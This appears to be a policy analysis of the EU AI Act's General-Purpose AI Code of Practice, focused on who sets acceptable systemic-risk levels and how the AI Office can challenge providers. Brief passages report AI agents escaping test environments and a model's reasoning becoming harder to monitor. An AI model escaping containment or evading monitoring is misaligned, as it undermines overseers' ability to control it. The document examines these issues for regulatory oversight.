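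Some of the variation between providers is legitimate, because equally capable models can need different safeguards depending on who has access to them. But differences in access don't justify one company tolerating more harm to the public than another.

Lena argues that the deeper problem is value judgements that look like technical choices. Her clearest example is from the system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a request during a test of its abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. She considers this cautious choice defensible, but OpenAI does not identify it in the card as a choice to risk overestimating the model's abilities rather than underestimating them.

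Suppose a model solves 30 of 100 hacking tasks, fails 45 and refuses 25. It scores 55% if refusals count as successes, 30% if they count as failures, and 40% if the testers leave them out. If a tier begins at 50%, only the first method puts the model in it. Two providers with the same tiers and the same results could therefore reach different findings if they count refusals differently.

Her second example concerns how much risk to accept. The same card reports that monitoring Astra's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. OpenAI released the model anyway, treating its alignment as the main safeguard, and claimed that it would not accept any further loss of monitorability. Better science could measure how much monitorability had been lost, but not determine how much loss is too much.

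Hugging Face similarly objected that the third draft left developers to define both "harmful" and "manipulation", although their commercial interests may at times conflict with public health. The final Code narrows the definition by describing harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, but providers still have to decide when persuasive advertising becomes distortion.

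Outsiders can do some of the comparing. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) presents the EuroSafeAI Systemic Risk Index, which grades models on the Code's four specified risks using existing safety benchmarks. It runs the benchmark items as originally written, reworded with the same intent, and in more realistic scenarios where the model acts as an agent. Users can see which benchmarks produced a grade and switch between average and worst-case results.

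The choice between average and worst-case scores matters a great deal. A model that scores 90, 85, 80 and 25 out of 100 on four safety benchmarks averages 70, but its worst score is 25. The index makes this choice visible, whereas companies typically make it internally. But the index relies on public benchmarks and does not cover providers' private tests, so it can show that two models behave differently but not what level of risk their providers accept.

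### Best practice among providers

A standard that depends on what providers accept may only require what they already do. ALLAI suspects that this is largely what happened. It argues that the Code in effect formalises the existing policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and links this to closed-door workshops with providers late in the drafting. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that parts of civil society accused the drafters and the AI Office of giving American technology companies privileged access. Others praised the process as inclusive but found it too fast and too technical for many groups to follow.

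The Code's similarity to company policies is weak evidence of undue influence, because hardly anyone except those companies had written rules of this kind when the drafting began. Independent experts would probably have started from the same texts. The workshops are a better reason for concern, because absent groups could not respond to what the companies said there.

The Code often requires more than best practice, so its definition of best practice is less of a loophole than it looks. Commitment 1 requires a state-of-the-art Framework, and the glossary defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice. Under the recitals, appropriate measures will often have to meet that standard, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. A provider must also keep a record of why it chose a particular practice, in case the AI Office asks. Even best practice would be an improvement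 for most companies. In the outside scoring described earlier, a company that copied the best of its peers on every criterion would score three times the median.

These duties concern methods, however, and a provider can use excellent methods and still accept too much risk. It could hire the best testers, model every route to harm, publish a careful probability distribution, and then decide that an attack causing €1 billion in damage every five years is acceptable. State-of-the-art testing would not show that this decision was wrong. The provider would still have to justify its limit, so the limit it can set depends mainly on how sceptically the AI Office reads the justification.

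### What the defenders have actually argued

The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the chapter published a statement with it, which the Future of Life Institute edition reproduces. They called the result the best framework of its kind in the world and mentioned "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" without listing them, but they did not directly defend provider-set levels. They wanted a review about every two years, ongoing guidance from the AI Office, and a 100-person AI safety unit within the Office. This may mean they expected the Office to supply more of the missing standard over time, but they did not say so.

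Before the drafting, one vice-chair, Markus Anderljung, had written a paper on risk thresholds with Koessler and Schuett that argued for combining the two kinds of threshold. That argument supports tiers, and it would also support requiring companies to state a limit.

The most developed defence of letting providers set the level is the criminologist John Braithwaite's 1982 argument for "enforced self-regulation". Under his proposal, each company writes rules suited to its own business, a public agency approves them or sends them back as too lax, and breaking the approved rules is an offence. Braithwaite thought this would produce stricter and better-fitting rules than a government could write for everyone. Under the Code, providers also write their own rules, but the AI Office is not required to approve a Framework before the provider relies on it. Braithwaite's argument therefore supports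 a stronger system than the Code's.

Cary Coglianese and David Lazer concluded in 2003 that making companies plan for themselves works best when the companies differ too much for one technical rule and regulators cannot easily measure the results. Systemic risk clearly meets the second condition, but the first is more doubtful because the Code covers perhaps 5 to 15 providers that build similar products in similar ways. If they are alike enough, prescribing specific safeguards would be the better choice under this theory, at least for common problems such as protecting weights from theft. The Code does roughly this in its security appendix, which lists detailed measures that a provider must adopt or replace with equivalents.

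*The AI Act's GPAI Code* (2025), written about the second draft, applies a similar theory to AI. It argues that co-regulation, in which companies and public authorities share the work of making rules, suits risks from innovation because companies can take account of each product's context. It also reports that AI providers often prefer to assess themselves, while regulators and civil society groups want compulsory third-party audits, particularly for high-risk applications.

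Supervised self-regulation is a respectable idea with a long history, but how well it works depends on the supervisor. In November 2026 the Commission's two advisory groups on science and on ethics suggested that Europe does not yet have enough supervisory capacity of its own. Their joint statement, *The next phase of artificial intelligence* (Ethics Advice Mechanism), urges Europe to expand its ability to evaluate AI independently of the companies that develop it.

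### The complaint that the Code goes too far

Industry has mostly complained that the Code is too strict. Meta refused to sign partly for that reason. According to Chatham House, Google's Kent Walker promised to sign but warned that the Code could slow Europe down. Neither complaint is specifically about acceptance criteria. Commitment 4 lets companies write their own criteria, so they have less to fear from it than from most other parts of the Code.

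Martin Ebers argued in *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that the Code's third draft added duties that the Act does not contain. His main safety example was the requirement for external evaluators, since Article 55 requires adversarial testing but does not require an outsider to do it. He said the Commission could not lawfully approve such additions through an implementing act, because implementing acts may carry out a law but may not amend or supplement it.

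Ebers did not discuss acceptance criteria, but his reasoning could also apply to Measure 4.2, because Article 55 does not expressly prohibit a provider from selling a model whose remaining risk is too high. ALLAI agrees with the industry side that the acceptability test goes beyond the Act, but wants to replace the test with something stricter.

Two good replies are that a provider that dislikes the test does not have to sign the Code, and that the Commission can no longer make the Code binding on everyone. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that the Digital Omnibus deleted the Commission's power to give a code general validity, so the Code's detailed rules bind only its signatories. Ebers anticipated part of this, arguing that even a voluntary code would probably shape how the Commission interprets and enforces the Act. A non-signatory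 may well find that the AI Office expects something similar to Commitment 4.

The overreach complaint also best explains why the Code sets no level. If the drafters had capped systemic risk at, say, one catastrophe in 10,000 years, critics could have asked which article of the Act allowed them to choose that number. Provider-set criteria are easier to defend as a way of carrying out an open-ended duty to mitigate. This concern may be one of the "legal constraints" the chairs mentioned, but that is an inference.

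### Who sets the level elsewhere

Other laws divide the work differently. The table compares the Code with EU rules on railways and medical devices and with two American state laws on advanced AI. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act appears twice because the governor secured amendments after the legislature passed it.

| Regime | Who sets the acceptable level | What the text specifies | Who checks before use |
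|---|---|---|---|
| EU railways, Regulation 402/2013 as amended in 2015 | The law, for failures of technical functions | At most 10^-9 failures per operating hour if a failure could directly cause an accident with many deaths; 10^-7 if it would typically affect very few people but kill at least one | An independent assessment body |
| EU medical devices, Regulation 2017/745 | The manufacturer | No number; risks must be acceptable when weighed against the benefits to patients | A notified body, except for most of the lowest-risk devices |
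| California, SB 53 | The developer sets thresholds; the law has no test of acceptability | Covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Nobody |
| New York, RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | The law, through a general standard | No release if it would create an "unreasonable risk" of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Nobody |
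| New York, RAISE Act as amended | The developer | Similar to California's | Nobody |
| The Code | The provider | No number; each systemic risk and the overall risk must be acceptable | Independent evaluators test the model, with exceptions; the AI Office receives the Model Report |

The railway rules come closest to what the critics want. A company planning a significant change to the railway, such as a new signalling system, can show that a risk is acceptable by following recognised technical rules, by comparing the changed system with a similar one already in safe use, or by estimating the risk explicitly. The numbers in the table are targets for the design of electronic systems. Once a company meets the target for a type of failure, it does not have to make that failure any rarer.

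At a rate of 10^-9 per hour, a single device running all year would fail dangerously about once in 114,000 years, but a network of 10,000 devices would have one such failure about every 11 years. Because the risk adds up across devices, these rates cannot serve as a limit for the whole railway, and the regulation rules out that use. Marginal-risk clauses have the same gap, since many acceptable additions can produce a total that nobody approved.

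Numbers of this kind work for railways because engineers know how often components fail and what happens when they do. A language model has no comparable components, and its dangerous uses depend on the choices of criminals, who adapt when a safeguard blocks them. The railway target also does not cover design errors, including software faults. The company must control those through quality and safety processes, because nobody can look up a failure rate for them. Most of the risk from an AI model is much more like a design error or deliberate misuse than a component failure, so even the railway rules would rely heavily on process to control it.

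The independent check does transfer. The railway company still declares that the risks are acceptable, as a provider does under the Code, but it has an assessment body's report on how it carried out the analysis and on the results.

Medical devices are the closest match overall. Manufacturers decide which risks are acceptable, usually by following ISO 14971, an international standard that requires them to set criteria but doesn't specify the levels. There are thousands of kinds of device, from hip implants to insulin pumps, and no single number would suit them all. Similarly, a general-purpose model can cause many unrelated kinds of harm.

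But for most medical devices beyond the simplest, a notified body (an organisation designated by a national authority) examines the manufacturer's evidence before the device goes on sale. The manufacturer also has to weigh the risks against the benefits to patients, who usually consent to the treatment. The victims of a cyberattack get no benefit from the model the attacker used and never agreed to the risk. ALLAI's request that providers demonstrate the public benefit of a risky model would bring the Code closer to medical practice in one respect, but it could also give providers an easy excuse, since almost any capable model has large benefits for somebody.

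The notified bodies are also an imperfect model. Manufacturers choose and pay them, so a strict one may lose business. A German notified body certified the quality system of the French company PIP, which was secretly filling breast implants with industrial silicone. An auditor who mainly reviews documents may miss deliberate fraud.

SB 53 is the closest comparison in subject matter, and it is weaker than the Code on this point. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, though only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework. The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds, assesses catastrophic risk and reviews the results when deciding on release, but the developer does not have to find the risk acceptable. The law's strength is public accountability, because the developer has to publish its framework, follow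 it and avoid materially false statements about its catastrophic risks.

New York's original text instead prohibited releases that posed an "unreasonable risk". That standard has no numerical threshold, but it is external, because a court could decide that a company's judgement was unreasonable. Judges routinely apply such standards when a factory or a surgeon causes harm. However, a court would normally rule only after a release, which is too late for the worst risks. The amended law, which takes effect in January 2027, drops the prohibition and follows California more closely.

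The Code is therefore stricter than both American laws on whether a model may go ahead, but looser than the EU's own product rules on who checks that decision. Making the provider do the assessment is not unusual. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* found that the duty falls mainly on providers in the EU, South Korea, Kenya and Japan, the jurisdictions in its sample that had legislated on systemic risk in any depth.

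### Minimum tiers, shared tiers and outside approval

The AI Office could set a minimum without writing every provider's criteria. It could, for example, require identity checks for advanced cyber use and strong protection of the weights for any model able to solve half of a set of eight-hour hacking tasks. Providers could add stricter tiers but could not wait for a higher capability level before applying these safeguards. In principle, the Office could do this through guidance, because signatories have agreed to interpret the Code in accordance with its guidance on the AI Act. But a rule this specific might go beyond interpretation, so revising the Code would be legally safer.

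A minimum tier would stop a provider from setting its tiers unreasonably high. It would still be useful after models had passed it, because the safeguards would remain compulsory. The Office would have to add higher tiers often, probably every few months at the current pace. A public test would encourage providers to train for it or, if they wanted to stay below the tier, to test less thoroughly. The Office would need private tasks and its own testers to prevent this. It could reasonably begin with cyber offence, where the tests are best, and leave manipulation until there is a test good enough to enforce.

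Shared tiers would make companies easier to compare. Providers could agree on them in the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office already chairs, or the Office could revive the second draft's idea of a common scale. But providers might agree on tiers that all of them can easily meet. The tiers would then become the kind of best practice that critics already worry about, and the regulator would appear to endorse them. Involving civil society groups and independent scientists would help, as would publishing the reasons for each tier.

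A common unit may be more valuable than common tiers. If every provider had to state the highest yearly chance of a billion-euro cyberattack it would tolerate from its model, the AI Office could compare the answers even though the tiers differed. A provider that wrote 5% when its competitors wrote 1% would face pressure to justify the difference. The numbers would be rough, and providers' lawyers would oppose them because a written limit is easier to hold against a company than a vague promise. Submitting the numbers to the AI Office in confidence would reduce that fear, but the public could not then compare them.

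Lena suggests a lighter reform for the next revision of the Code. The AI Office would maintain a public taxonomy of the points in a model's life where developers have to make value judgements, such as how to count refusals or when to stop testing. Each provider would match its decisions to that list and explain the principles behind them. The regulator would not prescribe the answers, but it could see which companies make similar choices and which consistently differ from the rest. This seems well worth doing, since it would cost little and would catch choices that a numerical limit misses. Its weakness is that a provider could explain a bad decision clearly and still act on it.

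Outside approval would be the most far-reaching option. The Office could approve each Framework, as in Braithwaite's scheme, or an independent body could approve each model before release. ALLAI counts the lack of model-specific approval among the Code's weaknesses. *The AI Act’s GPAI Code* proposes a compromise in which high-risk models would need independent audits and lower-risk ones could rely on self-assessment with regulatory oversight.

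Approving Frameworks is feasible because there are few providers, and each would need only one approval plus updates. Approving every model would require far more staff and could delay releases by months. The Office might also become reluctant to challenge a model it had approved. Access to the companies would matter as much as staff numbers. Lena mentions a Hungarian proposal to place EU safety teams inside the leading laboratories, and Anthropic has committed to hosting outside evaluators.

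A sensible arrangement would let providers estimate their risks and choose their safeguards, but require them to state their limits in a common unit and get the Office's approval for them. Individual models could need prior approval only if they reach a provider's top tier. Mistakes would do the most damage there, and the company has to write a new tier anyway. Commercial pressure is also greatest there, because these are the company's newest and most valuable models.

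How much of this could work would depend on the legal route. A revised Code would still bind only the companies that chose to sign it, so a strict minimum might lead some current signatories to decline, as Meta has. Requiring approval before release would almost certainly need an amendment to the Act, since Article 55 gives the AI Office no power to license models.

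## How the AI Office can challenge a provider's judgement

Neither the Act nor the Code requires the AI Office to approve a model before release. *Article 55* of the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) contains no approval step, and the Code only requires the provider to deliver its Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office then thinks a risk is too high, the model is probably already on the market, and the Office has to use its enforcement powers to change anything.

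These powers formally belong to the Commission. The European Commission's *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101* set out the rules for using them, and each step has its own conditions.

### From the Model Report to a fine

Suppose the provider in the cyber example releases its Tier 2 model. As before, it estimates 0.005 additional attacks a year against a limit of 0.01, assuming 50 criminal groups and filters that stop nine in ten. The Office has police data that suggest 150 groups, which would raise the estimate to 0.015.

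The Office would normally start with a technical compliance dialogue. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these dialogues the Office's "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where they are not enough. The Office could ask how the provider arrived at the figure of 50. A provider that had guessed might accept the higher number, tighten its filters and update its report.

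If the provider refuses, the Commission can send a formal request under Article 91, even if it does not suspect a breach. It can ask for the documentation the provider keeps under Articles 53 and 55, and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. In this case, the Office might ask for the results of every filter test and the evidence on criminal groups.

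Article 92 lets the Office run its own tests on the model, after consulting the AI Board, if the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient to assess compliance or if the Office is investigating systemic risks at EU level. In the second case, it does not have to request information first. The investigation may follow a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning from the panel of independent scientists, but does not need one.

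The Commission may appoint outside experts and request access to the model, including its source code. Draft procedural rules would extend this access to the weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*. A provider that refuses access risks a fine. Voluntary testing does not guarantee access. For example, Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not give Britain's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before its release.

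If the Office's testers get past the filters in a quarter of their simulated attacks rather than a tenth, the model would add 0.0125 attacks a year even with only 50 groups, which is above the provider's own limit. With 150 groups, it would add 0.0375.

The Commission can now request measures under Article 93, "where necessary and appropriate". It has three options:

- It can ask the provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and representation in the EU.
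- It can ask for mitigations if an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level.
- It can ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The first option does not cover Article 55, so the Commission cannot use it to demand a better risk assessment. The Commission must evaluate the model before requesting stronger filters. The text sets no such condition for withdrawing a model, even though withdrawal is far more drastic. EU law's general principle of proportionality would probably prevent the Commission from removing a model on weaker evidence than it needs to request a filter.

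The requirement to substantiate a concern also makes uncertainty a disadvantage for the Commission. Measure 4.1 requires the provider to allow for uncertainty in its safety margin, whereas Article 93 requires the Commission to support its concern with evidence. If the Commission's evaluators got results as scattered as METR's for GPT-5.6 Sol, the Code would require a wide margin from the provider, but the provider's lawyers would cite the same scatter as a reason to reject the Commission's request. The disadvantage is smaller because a "concern" requires less than proof.

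Before requesting a measure, the Office may open a structured dialogue in which the provider can offer commitments. The provider in the example might offer identity checks for advanced cyber use and a monthly test of its filters. The Commission can make these commitments binding and close the case. Many disputes will probably end this way, because the Office gets its safeguards and neither side has to go to court.

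The Commission can fine a provider that refuses a requested measure up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine providers for infringing the Act, failing to answer a request for information properly, or denying access for an evaluation. The Commission has to show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and give the provider a chance to respond to preliminary findings. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

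Because the Commission must show fault to punish a provider, it is hard to punish an honest disagreement. A provider that had decent evidence for 50 groups was not obviously negligent, even if the true number was 150. But the Commission can request a measure under Article 93, such as a change to the model's safeguards, without showing that the provider's original decision was at fault. A provider that then refuses will find it hard to claim that the refusal was unintentional.

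For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. The safeguards in the earlier cyber example cost €15 million a year. If the provider expected the maximum fine, skipping them for a year would save money on average only if the chance of being fined was below 2.5%. But fines must be proportionate, so the fine could be smaller. If it were €60 million, the chance would have to be below 25%.

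None of these articles sets a deadline for the Office or automatically suspends sales during a case. Unless the Commission requests a restriction early, customers can keep using the disputed model for months.

### Whether the Office can dispute the level

In that example, the Office could win without questioning the provider's limit. Suppose a second provider sets its limit at 0.2 attacks a year, or one billion-euro attack every five years. Its model adds 0.05 attacks a year without filters, so the provider releases it without them. The provider's testing is excellent, its margin is generous and it has followed its own criteria exactly. The Office can only object that the limit is too high.

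| What the Office disputes | Example | Main basis | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| The estimate | The provider assumes 50 criminal groups, and police data suggest 150 | Article 55, duty to assess | Good, if the Office has better evidence |
| The safety margin | The provider makes no allowance for filters failing more often than in its tests | Measure 4.1 | Good |
| Adherence to the provider's own criteria | The provider releases a model at 0.0125 attacks a year with a limit of 0.01 | Measure 4.2 | Very good |
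| The limit | The provider accepts 0.2 attacks a year | Measure 4.1, point (3); Article 93 | Good for an extreme limit, poor for a debatable one |

The phrase "state of the art" does little to help the Office challenge a provider's limit on acceptable risk. Article 55 applies it only to the protocols and tools for evaluating models, and the Code also applies it to methods, not to the level of risk.

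"Appropriate" is more useful, because the Code defines it partly as suitable for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A tier that allows a billion-euro attack every five years without requiring any filter is hardly suitable for mitigation. But the Office could not use the word to insist on a limit of 0.01 if a provider had chosen 0.02.

The best textual argument that "acceptable" refers to something outside the provider's own criteria comes from point (3) of Measure 4.1, which requires the provider to justify why using those criteria "ensures" that risks are acceptable. If "acceptable" meant only that the risk met the criteria, every provider would satisfy this requirement automatically. The recitals' rule that signatories must read the Code in light of its purpose also supports this reading.

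A provider could answer that the drafters deliberately let providers decide what level of risk is unacceptable, since the final text dropped the second draft's rule that signatories follow AI Office guidance on that level. This is a fair argument against the Office setting a limit for all providers in advance, but a weaker one against it rejecting a particular justification, because the final text still requires a justification. Martino Lena points out, though, that the Code leaves providers discretion over what counts as an adequate justification and how much to justify.

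The Commission also enforces the Act, and Article 101 does not make a breach of the Code punishable in itself. Signatories may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance with Article 55, but the Commission can remain unconvinced. Article 55 requires a provider to mitigate systemic risks, so the second provider is open to challenge because it has added no filters. If it had cut its figure from 0.05 to 0.02, it would have mitigated the risk, and the Office would have to argue that it had not done enough.

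Article 93 avoids much of this difficulty. Its condition for requesting mitigations does not mention the provider's criteria, so the Commission can apply its own view of how much risk is too much. After an evaluation, it can override the provider's acceptable risk level for one model without proving that the provider misapplied the Code, but it cannot as easily rewrite the limit in the provider's Framework. It would also have to explain its reasons, and other providers would expect the same treatment. After a few such cases, the Commission would have its own acceptable risk level, even if it had not published one.

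The Commission's role is more explicit when a company has not signed the Code, because Article 55(2) has the Commission assess the company's alternative means of compliance. Meta has not signed, so it cannot answer that it followed the Code's procedure, and the Commission can ask directly whether its safeguards are adequate.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, went further on 1 December 2026. According to the Hungarian news site Infostart's *Megállapodtak a tagállamok a mobil műholdas szolgáltatásokról szóló rendelet általános megközelítéséről* (2026), she told reporters that providers may not continue developing, marketing or using a model if its systemic risk is not acceptable, and that the Commission would use its enforcement powers fully. Measure 4.2 contains the same rule, but she mentioned it while describing the Act's own requirements. If the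 Commission takes this view formally, the acceptability test would apply to non-signatories too. A remark at a press conference does not establish that the Commission has done so, and she did not explain who decides what is acceptable.

### What the Office has asked since August

The first requests under Article 91 went out on 24 August 2026, as Mätzler reported. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* described them on 26 August.

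The Commission said on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies about safety, security and copyright, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). But Euractiv attributes that figure to the copyright requests alone. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the safety requests went only to some developers of the most advanced models, because the Commission had already been in close contact with others. Mondaq's account agrees with Euractiv's, so probably far fewer than 30 companies had to answer questions about systemic risk.

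The reported safety questions covered three subjects:

- how companies protect their models and physical infrastructure, including against theft by people or by AI;
- how much access they give external evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor a model once it is available to the public.

The Office called the document a "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that, for AI systems the Office supervises directly, a company need not answer a simple request but can be fined for a misleading answer. Article 91, which applies to models, does not distinguish simple requests from other requests. Euractiv reports that companies must answer, but that the Commission would send a second request before fining a company for not answering.

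By 11 October the Commission was reviewing the replies, which included some from Chinese companies, according to Arab48. It was still reviewing them on 9 November, eleven weeks after the first requests. On 6 November the Office sent new questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their agents had escaped test environments. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that companies did not always know what their own agents were doing.

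None of the questions described in these reports concerned acceptance criteria. The requests are not public, and Mätzler mentions additional questions about Article 55 without listing them, so some may have concerned these criteria. The Office has less need to ask signatories, because they already have to give it their unredacted Frameworks and Model Reports.

The November questions came closest to challenging a provider's judgement. According to Uuk, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they had changed their risk assessment after the incidents, and requested information on reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Martino Lena described how OpenAI released Astra despite a loss of monitorability, so questions about monitoring may lead the Commission to ask why OpenAI considered the remaining risk acceptable.

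Virkkunen said in November that requests for information always come first and that investigations were also possible. Nothing public suggests that, by early December, the Commission had evaluated a model under Article 92, asked a provider to take measures or fined anyone. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, urged the Commission to follow up its requests for information with every available step, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. The signatories included The Future Society, two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

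### Narrowing the choice through guidance

The Office can also reduce a provider's discretion before any dispute arises by explaining how it reads the Code. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study published on 28 October, does this for Commitment 8, which covers who in a company is responsible for systemic risk. The study interprets the four responsibilities in Measure 8.1 (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) by their ordinary meaning, legal context and purpose. It also compares them with practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with priorities and a detailed checklist.

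A provider could previously have defended almost any sensible division of responsibilities. The Code has not changed, but a provider that departs from the checklist can now expect questions about why. The study is not law, and it may not count as AI Office guidance of the kind signatories agreed to follow when interpreting the Code. Its influence will depend on whether the Office uses it when it reviews Frameworks.

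The same method would suit Commitment 4. The study draws on *effet utile*, the EU principle that courts should prefer an interpretation that gives a rule practical effect. That principle supports reading "acceptable" in point (3) of Measure 4.1 as more than "within the provider's own criteria". An interpretation of Commitment 4 could also specify what a justification must contain, such as a stated limit, the size of each allowance in the safety margin and the method for judging overall risk. It could settle whether a similarly safe model can serve as the reference for the next model, and confirm the view on marginal-risk clauses that the Office gave the Signatory Taskforce.

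Guidance of this kind would make providers' reasoning easier to check without choosing a level for them. Choosing a level would probably require revising the Code. According to Arab48, the Commission has already begun advising companies on how to evaluate their models and how long the evaluations should take.

### Staff and computing power

The chairs who drafted the chapter wanted 100 people in the Office's AI safety unit. Shortly before enforcement began, the evaluation unit had 36 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If the two units are comparable, the Office had just over a third of the staff the chairs wanted. With the expected 5 to 15 providers, there would be between two and seven people for each company to read Frameworks, Model Reports and incident reports and to test models. The Commission has since faced criticism over the pace and resourcing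 of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

The Office can get help from outside. Virkkunen has pointed to the 60-expert scientific panel, and Mätzler reports that the Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. The Office has also set up a whistleblower tool and a complaints channel for companies that build on other providers' models. These could be particularly useful for acceptance decisions, because an employee may know that a safety team objected to a release, and the Model Report does not have to record disagreement.

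The AI Office's small staff matters most when it evaluates models under Article 92. Two people might need a week to read a justification and ask for the source of one assumption. Showing that a provider's filters fail more often than the provider claims takes a team that can match the provider's testers, and the Commission needs that result before it can request mitigations. The open letter to EU leaders asks for the capacity to verify providers' claims about computing power and evaluation results, because the strictest duties currently depend on companies' own declarations.

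Greece's digital minister, Dimitris Papastergiou, made a similar proposal to his EU colleagues on 1 December. Newsit's *Παπαστεργίου* reports that he wants the AI Office to use the computing power of the EU's AI Factories to check safeguards independently, and that he argued governments cannot leave companies to decide how much risk societies can bear. More computing power would help the Office run its own tests, for example on a copy of an open-weight model. It would help less with closed models, which the Office would usually test on the provider's servers. For those tests, the shortage of skilled testers probably limits the Office more.
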